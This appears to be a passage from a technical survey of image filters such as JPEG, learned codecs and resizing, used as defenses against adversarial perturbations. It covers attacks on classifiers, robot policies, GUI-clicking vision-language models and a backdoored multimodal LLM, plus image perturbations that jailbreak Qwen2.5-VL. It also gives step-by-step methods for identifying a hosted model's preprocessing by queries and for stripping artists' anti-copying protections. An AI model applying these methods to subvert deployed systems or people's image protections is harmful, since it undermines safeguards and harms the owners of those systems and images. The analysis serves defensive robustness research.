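More attack steps remove much of the protection. The table shows CRDR's accuracy on a subset of 5,000 images against attacks at 4/255 that use CRDR's own gradients.

| Attack steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

The figures level off, and high realism stays ahead. Better accuracy on clean images explains only part of the lead. After 400 steps, high-realism CRDR kept 31% of its clean accuracy, while low-realism CRDR kept 17%.

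Comparisons between codecs support the claim less well. HiFiC was more robust than Hyperprior, its low-realism counterpart, but at 4/255 it was less robust than ELIC and the low-realism versions of MRIC and CRDR. Realism therefore can't be the only factor that matters, and the strongest evidence that it matters comes from only two codecs.

The tests also don't rule out gradient masking. At both settings, the loss around an image was about six times as rough with CRDR as with the classifier alone. At 8/255, gradients from a lower realism setting attacked high-realism CRDR better than its own gradients did (21.18% accuracy against 23.92%). At 16/255, the trained stand-in did better still. Attacks succeed at a large budget, so the gradients contain some information, but a better attack might still succeed at a small budget.

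Räber and colleagues suggest that a codec with perfect realism would be an ideal defense, since its output would always lie among natural images. However, Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits among Defense-GAN's own outputs, which counts against this suggestion. An attacker might also cause the decoder to invent details that belong to another class.

An attack that brought high-realism CRDR down to the level of the low-realism version at 4/255 would overturn the positive result. Räber and colleagues suggest looking for loss functions suited to realistic codecs, and for perturbations of the features that the codec preserves. A better optimizer made the attack on random filters far stronger in the 2022 retest, which is a reason to expect progress here too. Räber and colleagues also ran most experiments only once and left out diffusion-based codecs, which produce the most realistic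 images.

Even if the result stands, the benefit is modest. The team put CRDR in front of eleven of the best adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and it lowered the accuracy of every one. Without CRDR, those networks kept between 58% and 71% accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255.

#### A small test on a diffusion filter

Räber and colleagues also attacked a version of Lee and Kim's filter shortened to nine denoising steps. Attacking through a network trained to imitate the filter had broken Hyperprior but failed here, presumably because this filter's output varies too much from run to run to imitate. Accuracy was 69.0% under the attack at 8/255, compared with 68.0% without an attack.

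PGD with EOT through the whole filter reduced accuracy to an average of 28.1% over the second half of a 100-step attack, measured on 64 images that the system had classified correctly before the attack. Accounting for the clean images that the system misclassifies, this corresponds to an overall accuracy of about 20%. Only 14.1% of the 64 images were classified correctly at every step.

The attack processed about 16 images a day on each A100 graphics processor. The full filter alone took more than an hour to process 100 images on a smaller processor, while CRDR took 1.5 seconds. Few researchers can run large tests at that speed, so results for diffusion filters will probably come from small samples and short attacks for some time.

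### When the attacker comes after the compression

All these filters compress an image that the attacker has already altered. In April 2026, Evans and colleagues studied the opposite order, in which a platform compresses a clean image and the attacker then perturbs the compressed version before the classifier receives it. The perturbation never passes through the codec, so the attacker needs neither a differentiable JPEG nor BPDA.

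FGSM reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 23.4% on ordinary images and 8.5% on images compressed with JPEG first. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 18.72% and 13.14%. PGD reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero with or without JPEG.

Evans and colleagues call the mechanism "decision space reduction", meaning that compression shrinks the true class's lead over the other classes. They drew two-dimensional slices through the space around an image and found that the region with the correct label was smaller after compression. This explanation is also consistent with compression helping when it is applied after the perturbation, because it can then remove the part of the perturbation that moved the image across the decision boundary.

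Evans and colleagues' mathematical argument is weaker. If the true class leads by m, and a perturbation of size d can reduce that lead by at most L · d, the attacker needs a perturbation of *at least* m/L to change the label. They present m/L as an upper limit on the safe distance, but it is a lower limit, so the argument doesn't prove that compression brings the boundary closer.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The paper describes the budgets as identical, but its default settings list 0.01 for plain FGSM and 0.02 for FGSM after JPEG. Compression also lowers accuracy somewhat even without an attack, especially on 32 × 32 pixel images, and that loss contributes to the gap.

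## What simple filters do against attackers who do not adapt

Some attackers don't account for the filter. They may not know about it, or they may have printed a sticker or published a picture before the defender chose it. Even ordinary JPEG compression can change whether their attacks succeed, though how much it helps depends heavily on the attack.

### A sticker on a robot's gripper

In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked π0 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Both start from random noise and refine it into a short sequence of movements in ten steps, much as a diffusion model makes a picture. The attacker places a patch of 32 × 32 pixels over the gripper in the wrist camera's image. The patch covers only 2% of the image, but its pixels can take any value. Tae and Lee used π0's gradients to make the patch disturb the first of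 the ten steps as much as possible, then used the same patch for every task.

Without a patch, π0 completed 95% of its simulated tasks. The patch broke 99.8% of the tasks that the robot could otherwise do. Tae and Lee compressed the camera images with JPEG at five quality levels and ran 100 trials per level in each of four task groups. At quality 75 and above, the patch still broke 75–100% of the tasks in two groups and 38–94% in a third. At about quality 50 and below, it broke 0–12% in all three. In the fourth group, which has longer tasks, it still broke 16–21% even at quality 10. Some of those failures may have little to do with how the patch was optimized, because a patch of random pixels also broke 8.8% of the longer tasks.

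Compression reduced the robot's performance without the patch. It completed 71–100% of its tasks across the compression qualities, while its worst group had reached 87% without compression.

Tae and Lee also tested an attacker who includes JPEG compression when optimizing the patch. At quality 50, the static attack succeeded 2% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded 28.7% of the time. They conclude that JPEG can serve as a simple mitigation that needs no training, but not as a general defense against adaptive attacks.

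That is a fair reading of the attack that was tested, but 28.7% probably underestimates what an attacker could achieve. The paper reports the adaptive attack at only one JPEG quality setting. Also, if the filter compresses the 224-pixel image that the model receives, the patch lines up with JPEG's grid and fills exactly 16 of the 8 × 8 blocks, so the attacker controls every coefficient in them. An attacker could therefore restrict the search to patches that JPEG leaves almost unchanged.

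### Images given to vision-language models

Ran and Zhao (2026, *MissClick*) attacked two models that read a screenshot and an instruction and output the coordinates of a mouse click. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255 and tried to make the click either miss its button or land on a button of their choice. They computed the attacks without accounting for the filters, which were JPEG compression at quality 75 and a mild Gaussian blur.

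| Model and filter | Clean accuracy | Click misses | Click lands on attacker's button |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, blur | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
| UGround, JPEG | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

The filter itself causes some of the remaining misses. On OS-Atlas, JPEG compression without any attack makes the model fail at least 5.9% of the tasks that it otherwise gets right. Ran and Zhao state that their results don't establish robustness against an attack optimized through the filter.

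*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tests filters against a backdoor attack, both with and without adaptation. The attacker plants a backdoor in the part of the model that passes image features to the language model, then perturbs an image to trigger it. When the attacker did not adapt, JPEG cut the attack's success to 0% at every quality tested, and so did a strong enough blur. Rounding to 4 bits also cut it to 0%, but rounding to 6 bits left it at 98.9%. When the attacker optimized through each filter, success returned to 82.5–93.0% for JPEG, 97–98% for blur and about 99% for rounding.

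An attacker can also prepare for filters in general. *SteeringFrames* (2026) compares perturbations made with and without EOT to make the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B comply with harmful requests. A very slight blur, or JPEG at quality 100, suppressed the ordinary perturbation and left the model's accuracy on 265 questions about images at 70%. To suppress the EOT version, the defender needed a blur three times as wide, which lowered accuracy to 64%, or JPEG at quality 10, which lowered it to 60%.

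#### Attacks made on one model for use on another

Attackers who can't get gradients from a commercial model often compute perturbations on public models instead. Filters have a mixed record against these transferred attacks. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports targeted attacks on six commercial models that accept images. The strongest attack succeeded 80.3% of the time after JPEG at quality 75 and 77.8% after 4-bit rounding. Averaged over six filters, including total-variation minimization and a median filter, it succeeded 68.8% of the time. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that JPEG and rounding did poorly against transferred attacks on models that match images with text. *V-Attack* (2025) reports that its own attack on LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, was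 considerably resistant to blur and JPEG.

Simple filters weakened other attacks more. In *GapAttack* (2026), JPEG at quality 75 substantially reduced the success of attempts to force a chosen caption, and the highest remaining success rates were 31% and 35%. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tested perturbations made on one model against five models. After JPEG, they succeeded 4–8% of the time on everyday photographs and 12–36% of the time on pictures from a dataset of questions about written text. After random resizing and padding, they succeeded 6–12% of the time on the photographs.

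Transferability may explain part of the difference. A perturbation that has to fool unfamiliar models can't depend on one network's exact details, so JPEG has less to disrupt. In 2018, Wu and colleagues found that transferability and resistance to JPEG rose together. The attacks that JPEG stopped best also transferred badly. Ran and Zhao's targeted perturbations succeeded on the other model only 3.37% and 8.71% of the time, and Tae and Lee's small patch for π0 made π0.5 fail only 0.4% of its tasks.

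### Attackers who see only the answers

An attacker with no model to copy can still submit images to a system and read the labels. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) introduced the boundary attack, which starts with a misclassified image and moves it step by step towards the original. The paper tried the attack on two commercial classifiers from Clarifai. Later versions, such as HopSkipJump, submit many slightly different images near the decision boundary and estimate the boundary's direction by checking which ones change the label.

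*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) found that a resize or compression step unknown to the attacker severely hinders decision-based attacks, even when nobody meant it as a defense. Such a step turns many different images into the same output, so the attacker learns nothing from many of the queries.

Suppose the system shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels on each side by keeping some pixels and ignoring the rest. It keeps (224/1024)², or 4.8%, of them. If the attacker spreads a perturbation evenly over the picture, only 4.8% of its squared L2 norm reaches the classifier. To deliver the same L2 norm to the classifier as without the resize, the attacker must make the original perturbation's norm 1024/224, or about 4.6, times as large.

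The measurements agree closely. The table gives the average L2 perturbation that an untargeted HopSkipJump attack needed against a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

| Filter | Attacker ignores it | Attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, averaging neighbours (bilinear) | 25.5 | 6.0 |
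| Rounding to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Hyperprior, a learned codec | 25.1 | 15.8 |

In targeted tests with another attack, progress levelled off after about 10,000 queries per image, and attackers who ignored the filter never caught up with those who accounted for it, even with more queries.

#### Using the filter

If the filter crops or resizes, the attacker first shrinks the picture to the size the classifier expects. The filter leaves a picture of that size unchanged, so the attacker can run an ordinary attack on it. The attacker then calculates the smallest change to the full-size picture that produces the same small adversarial image after filtering. Because resizing is a linear operation M, this change is M⁺(x′ₘ − xₘ), where xₘ and x′ₘ are the small clean and adversarial images and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M.

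Rounding and JPEG don't allow this shortcut, because their outputs form a grid of separate points. The attacker instead applies the filter to each test image before submitting it, so that the differences between queries survive the defense's own filtering. The attacker then passes the estimated gradient back through a differentiable version of the filter, such as Shin and Song's for JPEG.

When images were compressed with JPEG at quality 60, an attacker who knew about the filter could fool the classifier with a perturbation less than half the size needed without the filter. This is probably because JPEG's rounding can enlarge a well-placed perturbation.

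Knowing the preprocessing did not always fully restore the attack. Against Hyperprior, the informed attacker still needed more than four times the perturbation distance required without a defense. When Sitawarin and colleagues chained resizing, cropping and JPEG, knowing the chain reduced the average targeted perturbation only from 283.1 to 153.7.

#### Finding out which filter it is

The attacker can identify the filter by guessing and checking:

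1. Start with two images that the system labels differently, and bring them together by binary search until they differ by one level in one pixel but still get different labels. This takes about 40 queries.
2. Guess a filter, such as a bilinear resize to 224 pixels.
3. Alter both images in a way that the guessed filter would erase completely, and submit them.
4. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before and both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, at least one label will probably change, because both images lie so close to the boundary.
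5. Repeat with new alterations until a wrong guess would have at most a 1% chance of passing.

Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on classifiers that the company Hugging Face hosts for public use, with ten models in each experiment.

| What the attacker has to find | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Any resize from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |
| A resize that at least two known models use | 49 |
| Any centre crop | 52 |
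| Any JPEG quality from 50 to 100 | 70 |

An attacker has to identify the filter only once per system. Even if that takes 632 queries, it adds only about 6% to an attack that uses 10,000 queries on its first image, and nothing to attacks on later images. Some attackers can skip this step. In 2018 Guo, Frank and Weinberger got past JPEG and 3-bit rounding by searching only low-frequency perturbations, without identifying either filter.

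Random filters are harder for an attacker who can only query the model, because the same image may get different labels on different tries. Sitawarin and colleagues cite studies in which adding a little random noise to the input impeded every query-only attack then available. An attacker could repeat each query and take the majority answer, but would then need many more queries.

Ordinary resizing helps much less against transferred perturbations, because the attacker doesn't need to query the target classifier. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), restoring the usual resizing and cropping to a set of classifiers under such an attack raised their average accuracy only from 86.16% to 87.79%. Resizing can even add a weakness. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022) built a query attack that exploits the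 scaling step together with the classifier, and most defenses designed for scaling failed against it.

### When the perturbation is the protection

When people perturb their own pictures to stop image generators from copying them, the copier runs the filter to remove the protection.

Styborski and colleagues studied copying by textual inversion, which leaves the generator unchanged and learns one new "word" for an object from a few pictures of it. The copier can then use that word in prompts. The table shows their similarity scores averaged over six protections, and a higher score means a closer copy.

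| What the copier does | Protected pictures, average | Unprotected pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Regenerates them with a diffusion model (Regen) | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Purifies them with a diffusion model (PDMPure) | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| JPEG, and trains only at high noise levels | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| JPEG, high noise levels, and ignores the background | 0.46 | 0.48 |

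JPEG alone recovered nearly two thirds of the lost similarity and beat both diffusion-based methods. Two additions to training recovered the rest. The first was to train on noisier versions of the images. This can avoid much of the perturbation because the protections act mostly at low and middle noise levels; at high levels, the loss gives their designers little gradient to follow. The second was to ignore errors outside the object, which helps because the perturbation also draws the new "word" towards the background.

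These tests are also static, but here the protected person is the one who did not adapt, because none of the six protections was optimized to survive this procedure.

#### A protection made to survive JPEG

*MetaCloak-JPEG*, from April 2026, backpropagates through JPEG compression to optimize its perturbation. Like BPDA, it replaces the rounding step with an approximation when computing gradients, in this case the identity function. About 70% or more of the random transformations during optimization include compression, and the minimum JPEG quality falls gradually from 95 to 50. The perturbation budget is 8 levels out of 255.

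The paper measures how much of the perturbation survives JPEG by taking the cosine similarity between the perturbation before and after compression, multiplying it by the fraction of the perturbation's size that remains (at most 1), and taking the square root. This score rose from about 35% to 91.3%, but a perturbation that survives may not stop anyone from copying a face.

The evidence that MetaCloak-JPEG actually protects pictures is thin. Its test used four pictures of faces and didn't train a copying model on the perturbed versions. Instead, it measured how badly a generator removed noise from them. The generator's loss was higher with MetaCloak-JPEG than with PhotoGuard, an older protection, at all nine JPEG qualities. The average difference was 0.125, about as large as the spread in the losses. At quality 60, the losses were 0.320 and 0.304, each with a standard deviation of about 0.13.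 The results table still contains a drafting note to fill in the exact numbers, so the figures may be provisional.

A related protection aims to make pictures useless for training classifiers. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) spreads the perturbation over all frequencies rather than one band. Classifiers trained on the protected pictures stayed near chance accuracy over a wide range of JPEG qualities.

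### Why the order of moves matters

Let v(δ, g) be the harm that a perturbation δ does to a classifier or a copier's model after a filter g. If the filter comes first, the attacker picks the most harmful perturbation for it, and the best choice of filter limits the harm to min_g max_δ v(δ, g). If the perturbation comes first, the person filtering picks the filter that most reduces its harm, which is then at most max_δ min_g v(δ, g). The second value is never larger than the first, so neither side does worse by moving second.

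For example, suppose one perturbation survives JPEG compression but not resizing, and another survives resizing but not JPEG. An attacker who knows which of the two filters a classifier uses can choose the perturbation that survives it. Someone copying a picture protected by either perturbation can try both filters, and one of them will remove the protection.

Someone who publishes a protected picture can't revise the copies others have downloaded, so a copier can try several JPEG qualities, change the training procedure, or wait for a better method. A perturbation that survives JPEG is still useful against the routine compression that social networks apply, because that compression isn't chosen to defeat it. Nobody has yet tested MetaCloak-JPEG against the full procedure from the textual-inversion study, which combines compression with changes to training.

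An adversarial sticker already on a robot's gripper can't change, so the operator may be able to stop it by compressing the robot's input images with JPEG at quality 50. This protection may only be temporary, because whoever prints the next sticker can optimize it to work through JPEG compression.
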